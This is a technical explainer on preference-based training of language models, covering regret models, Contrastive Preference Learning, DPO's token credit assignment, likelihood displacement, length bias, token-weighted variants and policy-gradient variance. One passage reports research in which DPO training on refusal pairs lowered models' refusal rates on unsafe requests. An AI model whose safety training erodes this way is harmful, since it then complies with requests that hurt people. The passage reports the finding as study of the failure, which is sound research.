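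### Why the two trajectories should share a starting state

The choice between summed reward and regret matters for short segments but not for complete responses to the same prompt. A finished response has no future reward, so its regret is $V^*(s_0)$ minus its total reward. Both responses have the same $V^*(s_0)$, which cancels in the comparison. Knox and colleagues note that the two models give identical predictions when transitions are deterministic and both trajectories start in the same state and end in terminal states.

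With deterministic transitions and no discounting, the optimal advantage of a step is its reward after potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but a learner assumes they judge by total reward. The learner then mistakes the optimal advantage for the reward. The labels cannot reveal this mistake when they compare complete trajectories with a common start, because the difference in total reward between two such trajectories equals the difference in total optimal advantage.

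The summed-reward and regret models can disagree when the starting states differ. Suppose the best possible answer earns 10 points on an easy question and 4 on a hard one, and the answers being compared earn 8 and 4. Summed reward favours the easy question's answer by 4 points, but regret favours the hard question's answer by 2, because it was the best one available. A label for this pair combines the quality of the answers with the difficulty of the questions, and the learner doesn't know how the judge weighed them.

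Knox and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two short driving segments. In one, a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car that was about to crash avoids the worst and is only scraped. Summed reward favours the first segment because only the second has lost points, while regret favours the second because its driver made the best choices available. The 2017 clips also generally began in different states, which the researchers acknowledged made the comparisons harder to interpret.

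Two agent runs share a start when they have the same task, files and tools. If they stop early, sharing a start isn't enough, because one may have reached a better position to continue from.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

If people judge by regret, their preferences contain information about which actions are optimal, and a policy can learn from them without a separate reward model. This is the idea behind Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. Like the proof that the bandit and sequential formulations agree, CPL expresses the optimal advantage through the policy's log-probabilities. Its basic form replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness of strength $\alpha$, which gives $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. Substituting this into the regret model gives

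$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_{\tau^+} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha \sum_{\tau^-} \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)$$

where $\tau^+$ is the preferred segment and $\tau^-$ the rejected one. Training adjusts the policy to make the observed preferences as likely as possible. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are 1, and the policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.8, and those in the rejected segment 0.8 and 0.2. The products are 0.64 and 0.16, so the predicted chance of the observed preference is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.16), or 80%. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each segment has one action and both begin in the same state.

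CPL still receives only one label for each pair of segments. If the policy gave two actions in the rejected segment probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, the loss would be the same as with 0.8 and 0.2, because the products are equal. Unlike step rewards in a table, the policy's action probabilities must sum to one in each state, so raising one action's probability lowers the others'. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited preferences that follow the regret model. With limited data, many policies can fit equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. CPL therefore gives the rejected segment less weight in the loss, which favours policies that keep the recorded actions likely.

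"Contrastive Preference Learning" tested its method, CPL, on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using segments of 64 steps. When policies observed numerical descriptions of the scene and each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL outperformed the earlier methods on five tasks. One of those methods learned a reward function and then trained a policy on it. In a separate timing test with images as input, CPL ran about 1.6 times faster than that method and used less than a quarter of the parameters. A program generated the preference labels from estimated regret, so these experiments don't show whether people judge segments by regret.

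Results with human labels were less consistent. On one dataset for a hopping robot, CPL scored 109, compared with 89 for the method that learned a summed reward. On a dataset for a walking robot, CPL scored 48 and the summed-reward method scored 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels for the walking robot didn't follow regret closely, because a single person had produced them using rules planned in advance.

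### Judgements that do not divide into steps

Summed reward and regret both add up a number for each step, but some qualities of a response depend on how its parts fit together. Suppose a report states a company's profit twice, using figure A or figure B each time. A judge who cares only about consistency gives AA and BB one point each, and AB and BA zero. No reward that scores each statement separately can reproduce these scores. Under such a reward, the combined total for AA and BB includes the score for each figure in each position once, and so does the combined total for AB and BA. The two totals must be equal, but the judge's totals are 2 and 0.

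Rewards for individual steps are also hard to assign when one error makes the whole trajectory worthless. Suppose a correct ten-line proof is worth 10 points and a proof with any wrong line is worth 0. Giving each correct line 1 point and each wrong line −9 produces the right total for proofs with no errors or one error, but a proof with two errors gets −10 instead of 0. A single reward for the whole proof can represent the judgement exactly, though it doesn't identify which lines are wrong.

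A step reward can also represent these judgements if it depends on everything that came before. For example, the second profit figure could earn a point only if it matches the first. Researchers call such a reward non-Markovian when the state doesn't already contain the necessary history. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) built Preference Transformer, a reward model that scores a segment as $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$. Each reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the segment up to step $t$, and its weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, so a few important steps can dominate the score.

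Kim and colleagues themselves labelled pairs of segments, then trained agents on the rewards that different models learned from those labels. The table gives average scores, which are success rates for robot-arm tasks and scores relative to an expert for the other tasks. The history-based model used an LSTM, an older type of network with memory, and gave every step equal weight.

| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Current state and action only | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
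|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The learned weights rose sharply at important moments, such as when the four-legged robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. But the experiment doesn't establish that human judgement caused the whole improvement, because Preference Transformer also did well when a program produced the labels by adding up ordinary step rewards. Kim and colleagues suggest that using history may give the agent a reward that is easier to learn from. They also trained their agents on $\hat r_t$ without the weights, so the agents did not optimise the weighted sum that had explained the preferences.

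Preference Transformer's average lead over summed reward fell from about 21 points to 8 when Hejna and colleagues later used the same human labels for hopping and walking with a stronger implementation of summed reward. They did not repeat the maze tasks, where the lead had been largest. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) also achieved results competitive with transformer-based and non-Markovian reward models without learning a separate reward function.

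The need for history is clearer in a task where Kim and colleagues used 300 human preferences to teach a one-legged robot to do a double backflip. Preference Transformer succeeded, while a reward based only on the current state and action failed. The robot's position and speed don't show whether it is on its first or second rotation, so a reward that depends only on them cannot distinguish a double backflip from a single one. Adding a count of rotations to the state would supply the missing information. A language model's state already includes the full text so far, but a reward model that scores each sentence in isolation ignores the earlier text.

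## What does DPO assume when it scores whole responses?

DPO scores a response by the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. This score is a sum over tokens, but a preference label shows only which of two responses should have the larger sum. With unlimited comparisons, such labels would be enough to give every token the right credit. Real training covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the result also depends on how changing one token's probability affects the others.

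### From the bandit optimum to the DPO loss

RLHF first fits a reward model and then searches for the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the two stages. They took the formula for the best policy over complete responses and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

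The normalising constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it impractical to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other therefore removes it:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

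With the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, each response has an implicit reward of $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. The DPO loss is smallest when these rewards make the observed preferences as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

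Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written as a log-ratio of this kind by adding a suitable constant for each prompt. These constants change neither the preferences nor the best policy, so the form loses no generality.

If $\beta$ is 0.1, a policy that doubles the preferred response's probability and halves the rejected one's assigns the observed preference a probability of only 53%. A probability of 88% requires a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios. If each response has 100 tokens, the policy could reach that difference by raising the log-probability of every preferred token by 0.1 and lowering that of every rejected token by 0.1. Lowering a single rejected token's log-probability by 20 would give the same loss.

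### Each token's log-ratio as an advantage

*From r to Q* interprets the same loss at the token level. By the telescoping identity, $\beta$ times the optimal policy's log-ratio for a token equals that token's optimal advantage. DPO can therefore represent the best policy for any token-level reward, provided that both responses start from the same prompt and run to their end. As with Contrastive Preference Learning, unlimited accurate preferences would determine every token's credit, but limited data can fit many ways of dividing credit among the tokens.

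*From r to Q* used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a language model, to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers changed a correct summary to describe a $250,000 offer for a management position, then calculated each token's implicit reward. The tokens containing the two errors stood out, while the other tokens received similar rewards in both versions. A few examples cannot show how often the method finds the right token, and the researchers presented the result as a qualitative sign of credit assignment and called for larger studies.

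The same work tested the prediction that, if log-ratios are advantages, searching for the response that the optimal policy makes most likely is equivalent to searching with a reward model and a value function. Beam search looks for the most likely response by extending several partial responses at once and keeping the most likely ones. Using five beams instead of one raised win rates against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 test prompts. More beams produced much longer summaries and lower win rates, which the researchers attributed to over-optimising the learned reward. The reported tests cover only DPO models, so they cannot separate the benefit of learned token rewards from any general benefit of searching for more likely text.

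### What one training pair changes

The gradient shows which probabilities a pair pushes up or down. For one pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is one half at the start of training, when both implicit rewards are zero. It grows if the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the policy learns the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without it.

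Suppose the prompt asks whether 2+2 is even. The preferred answer is "2+2=4, so it is even" and the rejected answer is "2+2=5, so it is odd". With $\beta$ at 0.1, training starts with these weights on the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities:

| Part of the answer | Weight in preferred answer | Weight in rejected answer | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2+2=" | +0.05 | −0.05 | Cancels exactly |
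| "4" or "5" | +0.05 | −0.05 | Favours the correct sum |
| ", so it is" | +0.05 | −0.05 | Cancels only in part, because the earlier text differs |
| "even" or "odd" | +0.05 | −0.05 | Favours "even" after "4" and opposes "odd" after "5" |

The shared beginning cancels because both answers have the same tokens in the same states. After the answers split, every token has the same weight, whether or not it caused the preference. The word "odd" follows correctly from the mistaken sum, but DPO penalises it as much as the mistake. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a rejected answer names Sydney as Australia's capital "as it is the largest city". The explanation is fluent and isn't the source of the error, but DPO penalises it in full.

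DPO gives every token in a response equal weight, but it can change their probabilities by different amounts. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, note that the absolute values of the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits sum to $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This sum is 0.02 for a token with a probability of 99% and 1.4 for one with a probability of 30%. A surprising word therefore contributes much more to the update than a predictable word such as "so", even if the surprising word is irrelevant to the preference.

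### Why preferred answers can become less likely

During DPO training, the probability of the preferred response often falls along with that of the rejected one. The loss can still decrease as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Weighting tokens equally is not enough to make the preferred response less likely. If a model stored separate logits for every state, a small update on one pair would always make the preferred response more likely. A real model uses the same parameters in many states, so an update that lowers the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the preferred one.

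Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculated the effect of one small training step. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. The preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

The preferred response's log-probability falls when the inner product of the two gradients, $g_w \cdot g_l$, exceeds the squared length of the preferred response's gradient, $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2$ is 1, $g_w \cdot g_l$ is 2 and $\|g_l\|^2$ is 5, the preferred log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one by −3, in units of the step size. The margin grows by 2 even though both responses become less likely.

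The lost probability must go to other responses. Jian and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for the product of 11 and 12 and trained it on five correct and five incorrect answers, leaving the model's most likely answer out of both groups. Training raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. DPO can therefore reinforce a model's most likely answer if that answer is wrong and never appears among the rejected responses.

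Pal and colleagues (2024) suggested that pairs with nearly identical text cause preferred responses to lose probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Unintentional Unalignment* and offered a different account. They call the fall in probability likelihood displacement, which is benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on one prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

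| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Included "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Included "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Included "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

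An answer of one token leaves no credit to divide, so likelihood displacement doesn't require a mistake in credit assignment within a response.

Razin and colleagues trace it partly to the vectors that a model uses to turn its internal state into logits. Suppose these vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", and "No" is the preferred response over "Never". If training changes only the internal state, it moves that state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 1). Adding this vector to the state changes the logits by −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises most. This happens because the vectors for "No" and "Never" are so similar that subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share, and the remaining difference points toward "Yes".

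In longer responses, a similar effect also arises from hidden embeddings, the vectors that a model computes from the text so far. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is $H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$. The score has the same form as the gradient condition but the opposite sign, so a high score predicts that the preferred response's probability will fall.

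To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a preference dataset and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in subsets with higher CHES scores and gained probability in subsets with low scores. Ranking pairs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict these losses. The results are evidence against similar wording as a general explanation for the losses, but they don't rule out a problem with pairs that differ by only a token or two.

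Displacement also undermined safety training. Razin and colleagues had models write two answers to each unsafe request and trained them to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so the models were trained to prefer one refusal over another. On the training requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding a loss term that directly rewarded the preferred responses.

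### How much decline should we expect?

Some decline is consistent with DPO working as intended. *From r to Q* points out that for responses drawn from the reference policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The right-hand side is negative whenever the two policies differ, so the average implicit reward of these responses must fall. In the earlier two-token example, the optimal policy raises the probability of AA from 25% to 53%, but the average log-ratio over the reference policy's four equally likely responses is −0.24.

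This argument also applies to preferred responses if they are typical of the reference policy. Developers often make them typical by fine-tuning the starting model on them before DPO. In the summarisation experiments, the implicit rewards of preferred responses fell with this fine-tuning but stayed above zero without it.

A falling likelihood is therefore not enough to show that training has failed. But the argument concerns an average and doesn't show that the lost probability goes to better responses. *From r to Q* warns that moving probability away from all the training data could cause overfitting. Prior fine-tuning also doesn't explain every case, because Razin and colleagues found similar displacement in models that had skipped it. The refusal experiment shows harm more directly, since it measured what the models wrote.

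### Length bias

Adding up log-ratios gives long responses more influence. If training raises the log-probability of every preferred token by 0.01, a 20-token response gains 0.2 and a 200-token response gains 2. When the preferred response is longer, the same small change per token reduces the loss more. Length also affects displacement. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high CHES scores often had a longer rejected response, because the hidden embeddings of different responses usually point in similar directions and a longer response adds more of them to the score.

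The sum cannot be the only cause of longer outputs. DPO made the answers of one Llama-3 base model 68% longer, but those of an instruction-tuned version only 3% longer (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*). Preference labels can also favour longer responses. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the base model, preferred responses average 269 tokens and rejected ones 235 (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*).

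Xiao and colleagues tried cutting the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. They argued that early tokens matter most, because later text builds on them, but that the many later tokens dilute their share of the score. In theory, comparing partial responses gives the same optimal policy as comparing whole ones if the comparison includes the value of the state each partial response reached. Their method leaves this value out and reuses the original label. When they completed the shortened responses and scored them with a reward model, the original ranking held in 91 to 99% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

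The table shows win rates in percent with plain DPO and with shortened pairs. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare answers, and the length-controlled score adjusts for that model's tendency to favour long answers.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 12.9 to 24.7 | 10.6 to 17.7 | 11.2 to 14.6 |
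| Llama-3-Base | 16.9 to 28.4 | 14.4 to 21.4 | 18.6 to 25.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 65.9 to 70.4 | 63.3 to 58.2 | 36.3 to 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 78.4 to 79.7 | 76.1 to 72.2 | 61.2 to 61.7 |

Shortening the pairs clearly helped the two base models. For the instruction-tuned models, it made answers 13 to 19% shorter and lowered the raw AlpacaEval score, so the benefit depends partly on how one values length.

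Another possible correction is to divide a response's score by its length. SimPO, a variant of DPO, uses the average log-probability per token and no reference policy. Length normalisation doesn't always help. When Huang and colleagues added it to their method, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 60.8 to 62.0, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 52.1 to 44.6.

### Giving tokens different weights

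Token-weighted variants of DPO replace the plain sum with

$$\beta \sum_{t} w_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $w_t$ is larger for tokens that seem more important. Plain DPO sets every weight to 1. Unequal weights give up the exact derivation, because the weighted sum of log-probabilities is no longer the log-probability of the response. Huang and colleagues accordingly describe the solution to their weighted objective as near-optimal. The case for weights is practical. They might direct limited data to the right tokens, but only if the method can identify those tokens.

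Existing methods use different signals to weight tokens. TIS-DPO compares the probabilities that two contrasting language models assign to each token, which requires prompting or training those models. TI-DPO uses gradient size and token position, and OTPO uses distances between hidden embeddings. AttentionPO, the method from Huang and colleagues, prompts the reference model to judge which response is better and measures its attention to each token as it does so. TDPO adds token-level KL terms to the loss but still weights all tokens equally, although it is often grouped with these methods.

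Huang and colleagues compared several of these methods on two versions of Llama-3-8B. The table gives win rates in percent against older GPT-4 models. The AlpacaEval win rates are length-controlled.

| Method | Base model, AlpacaEval | Base model, Arena-Hard | Instruct model, AlpacaEval | Instruct model, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.2 | 9.9 | 33.6 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 22.9 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 54.0 |
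| TDPO | 12.0 | 12.1 | 37.7 | 41.0 |
| TI-DPO | 9.9 | 10.1 | 35.4 | 38.7 |
| OTPO | 24.2 | 46.3 | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| AttentionPO | 21.6 | 49.7 | 60.8 | 52.1 |
| SimPO | 32.3 | 47.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

AttentionPO had the best average rank across all tests for both models, but plain DPO and SimPO, which weights the tokens within a response equally, each beat it in two of the four columns. The low scores for TDPO and TI-DPO are weak evidence against those methods, because DPO and SimPO used settings that earlier researchers had tuned for them, while TDPO, TI-DPO and OTPO did not.

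GAW-PO, from Dutulescu and colleagues, targets the overlap between gradients more directly. It weakens the penalty on a rejected token when that penalty would work against the preferred response in the same pair or against preferred responses in general. Across 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained with GAW-PO scored on average 0.97 points higher than with DPO and 0.65 points higher than with the best competing method. As $\beta$ decreased, allowing larger departures from the reference policy, DPO's performance deteriorated sharply while GAW-PO's kept improving.

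The weights in GAW-PO always lie between about 0.27 and 0.73, so the method changes both the total penalty that plain DPO puts on rejected responses and how that penalty is divided among tokens. Running DPO with a uniform weight, such as 0.5, on all rejected tokens would help separate the two effects.

Noisy labels are another reason to vary the weights. If someone marks the wrong response as preferred, DPO pushes every token after the split in the wrong direction. Zhu and colleagues derived weights that shrink when a label is likely to be wrong and the token has a large gradient. Since they couldn't observe the error rate or compute the gradients efficiently, their method, PORT, approximates these weights from the ranking of token probabilities within a training batch. They report that, on two preference datasets with added noise, PORT outperformed methods that adjust whole responses or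 pairs.

### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

A DPO-trained model can also act as a reward model, ranking new responses by their implicit reward. Earlier studies found that it often ranks them less accurately than an explicit reward model, which computes one number from the hidden embedding of the complete response. To find out why, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward model from the same language models, with the same data and loss.

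In a controlled test, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. The explicit and implicit models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2% right. The implicit models had learned to favour particular words, which had even lowered the scores of other words with the same meaning.

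Razin and colleagues explain this result by examining how training on one example changes the reward of another response. In an explicit model, the effect depends on how similar the responses' hidden embeddings are, and these tend to reflect meaning. In an implicit model, it also depends on whether the responses contain the same tokens. If they don't, raising one response's reward can lower the other's, even when the two mean the same thing. For a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed hidden embeddings, they proved that an implicit model ranks unseen tokens no better than chance.

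They then tested six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
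| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models did much worse when the wording changed but the task stayed the same. They did better when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, an exception that the theory doesn't explain. These figures measure how well the models rank existing responses, not the quality of the responses a DPO-trained policy writes.

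One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to produce good answers, which can be harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the task of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it couldn't produce any.

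The implicit model might also do worse because its score adds up a term for every token, so it depends on partial responses, while an explicit model uses only the finished text. To test this, the researchers trained explicit models on the hidden embeddings of all the partial responses as well. Using partial responses did not account for the gap between the two kinds of model, which suggests that the implicit model's weakness comes from tying rewards to the probabilities of particular tokens instead.

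## What is lost when every token shares one score?

DPO usually learns from existing responses, while algorithms such as PPO use scores for new responses that the policy generates during training. If the only reward is a score for the finished response, giving every token that score doesn't change the average direction of the update. But it adds noise, because the probabilities of tokens that had no effect on the score rise or fall along with those of the tokens that determined it.

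### One final reward gives one gradient

If REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action with reward $R$, its estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g_{\text{bandit}} = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

The sequential version multiplies each token's gradient by $G_t$, the sum of the rewards from that token onwards:

$$\hat g_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

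When the only reward arrives at the end, every $G_t$ equals $R$, so the two estimates are identical for every response. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, uses this identity to correct his earlier statement that multi-step training of language models has higher variance than single-step training.

The identity no longer holds when there are rewards along the way, such as marks for each line of a mathematical solution. Suppose three tokens earn rewards of 2, 0 and 1. The bandit version multiplies every token's gradient by 3, while the sequential version multiplies them by 3, 1 and 1. The second token cannot have affected the first token's reward, so including that reward in its multiplier adds noise without information. Both estimates are right on average, but Jang notes that the sequential one has lower variance in this case. The KL penalty in RLHF is also a reward for each token,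 so the two versions differ slightly even when the reward model scores only complete responses.

### How much noise does a shared score add?

Suppose a response consists of $T$ independent choices, each between two equally likely options. One choice decides whether the reward is 1 or 0, and the others have no effect on it. Each choice has its own parameter, and the gradient of its log-probability is +1/2 for one option and −1/2 for the other. Subtracting the average reward of 1/2 makes the score +1/2 or −1/2.

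For the deciding choice, the product of score and gradient is always +1/4, which favours the good option. For every other choice, the product is +1/4 or −1/4 at random, with an average of zero. The squared signal is 1/16, while the squared noise, summed over the other choices, is $(T-1)/16$. Averaging over $N$ responses divides the squared noise by $N$, so it equals the squared signal when $N = T-1$, or 199 responses for 200 choices. An algorithm that could identify the deciding choice would give the others an advantage of zero, and its estimate would contain no noise.

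Subtracting the average reward is already a large help. Without it, the same calculation gives $2T-1$ responses, or 399.

Pretraining reduces the noise further. Suppose 180 of the 200 choices have probabilities of 99% and 1%, while the other 20, including the deciding one, remain even. Near-certain choices usually have tiny gradients, so 26 responses are then enough. Ahmadian and colleagues argue more generally that high variance matters less for a language model than for a policy that starts from random parameters.

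Sharing parameters can make this problem worse. In the example, noise in the other 199 choices never affects the deciding one, but in a neural network, updating one token also changes the probabilities of others. Jang points out that the variance of a sum over $T$ tokens contains $T(T-1)/2$ covariances between pairs, so in the worst case the variance grows with the square of the length. This growth affects both formulations when the only reward arrives at the end.

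### What each algorithm subtracts

Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over actions sampled from the policy. In the bandit formulation, the baseline can depend on the prompt but not on any part of the response. In the sequential formulation, it can also depend on the tokens already written, so a token can have its own advantage even though the only reward comes at the end.

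REINFORCE can use the running average of all rewards so far as a baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the others from its own reward. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has −1/3.

**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the response being scored. In the example this gives 0.75 and −0.25, three quarters of the RLOO values. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that for $G$ responses the factor is always $(G-1)/G$, so changing the learning rate can compensate for it. Dr. GRPO, a variant, only subtracts the average, while GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With pass-or-fail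 rewards, this division gives extra weight to prompts on which success or failure is rare.

**PPO** usually combines its value network's predictions $V(s_t)$ through generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the actual reward minus $V(s_t)$. This is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. A lower $\lambda$ relies more on the predictions, which reduces noise but biases the policy update if they are wrong. If $\lambda$ is 0.95, a reward at the end of a 200-token response has a direct weight of only $0.95^{199}$, or about 0.00004, in the first token's advantage, so almost all of that token's credit depends on the value network.

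| Algorithm | Subtracts | Credit goes to | Clips the ratio for |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Running average of rewards | Response | Nothing |
| RLOO | Average of the other responses | Response | Nothing |
| GRPO | Group average, then divides by spread | Response | Each token |
| PPO | Predicted value of each partial response | Token | Each token |

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, as in the bandit formulation, but it applies clipping to each token separately, so it can switch off the update for one token and not for the next.

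### REINFORCE against PPO in 2024

PPO was the standard algorithm for RLHF when Ahmadian and colleagues compared it with simpler ones. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B for dialogue. Their most informative comparison is between REINFORCE with a running-average baseline and a per-token policy gradient, which uses a learned baseline for each partial response but no PPO clipping. The table gives win rates in percent on 1,000 test prompts, with GPT-4 judging each output against the reference summary or the dataset's preferred reply. The last column gives the average length of the Llama model's replies in tokens.

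| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Length, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Per-token policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error on a difference between two win rates is about two points. REINFORCE's leads of 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points over the per-token version are therefore evidence that sharing one score did no detectable harm, but not that it helped. By the gradient identity, the two methods differ only in their baselines and their handling of the KL penalty, so the comparison tests whether one learned value network was useful, and accurate credit for each token might still have helped.

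Other results from the same work suggest that the value network was of little use. As $\lambda$ fell from 1 to 0, making PPO rely more on predicted values, its reward fell steadily. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. Clipping matters little when the policy changes only slightly between generating a response and training on it.

PPO's poor result is harder to interpret because the Llama model trained with it wrote replies averaging only 16.5 tokens, less than half the length of those from the per-token policy gradient. This suggests that this PPO run went wrong, so the 23-point gap between PPO and REINFORCE is weak evidence about token-level training in general. The researchers also didn't compare GPT-4's judgements with people's. Even the models trained with the better methods wrote replies of only about 40 to 60 tokens, so the experiment cannot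 show how well a shared score would work over thousands of tokens, where the noise could be much greater.

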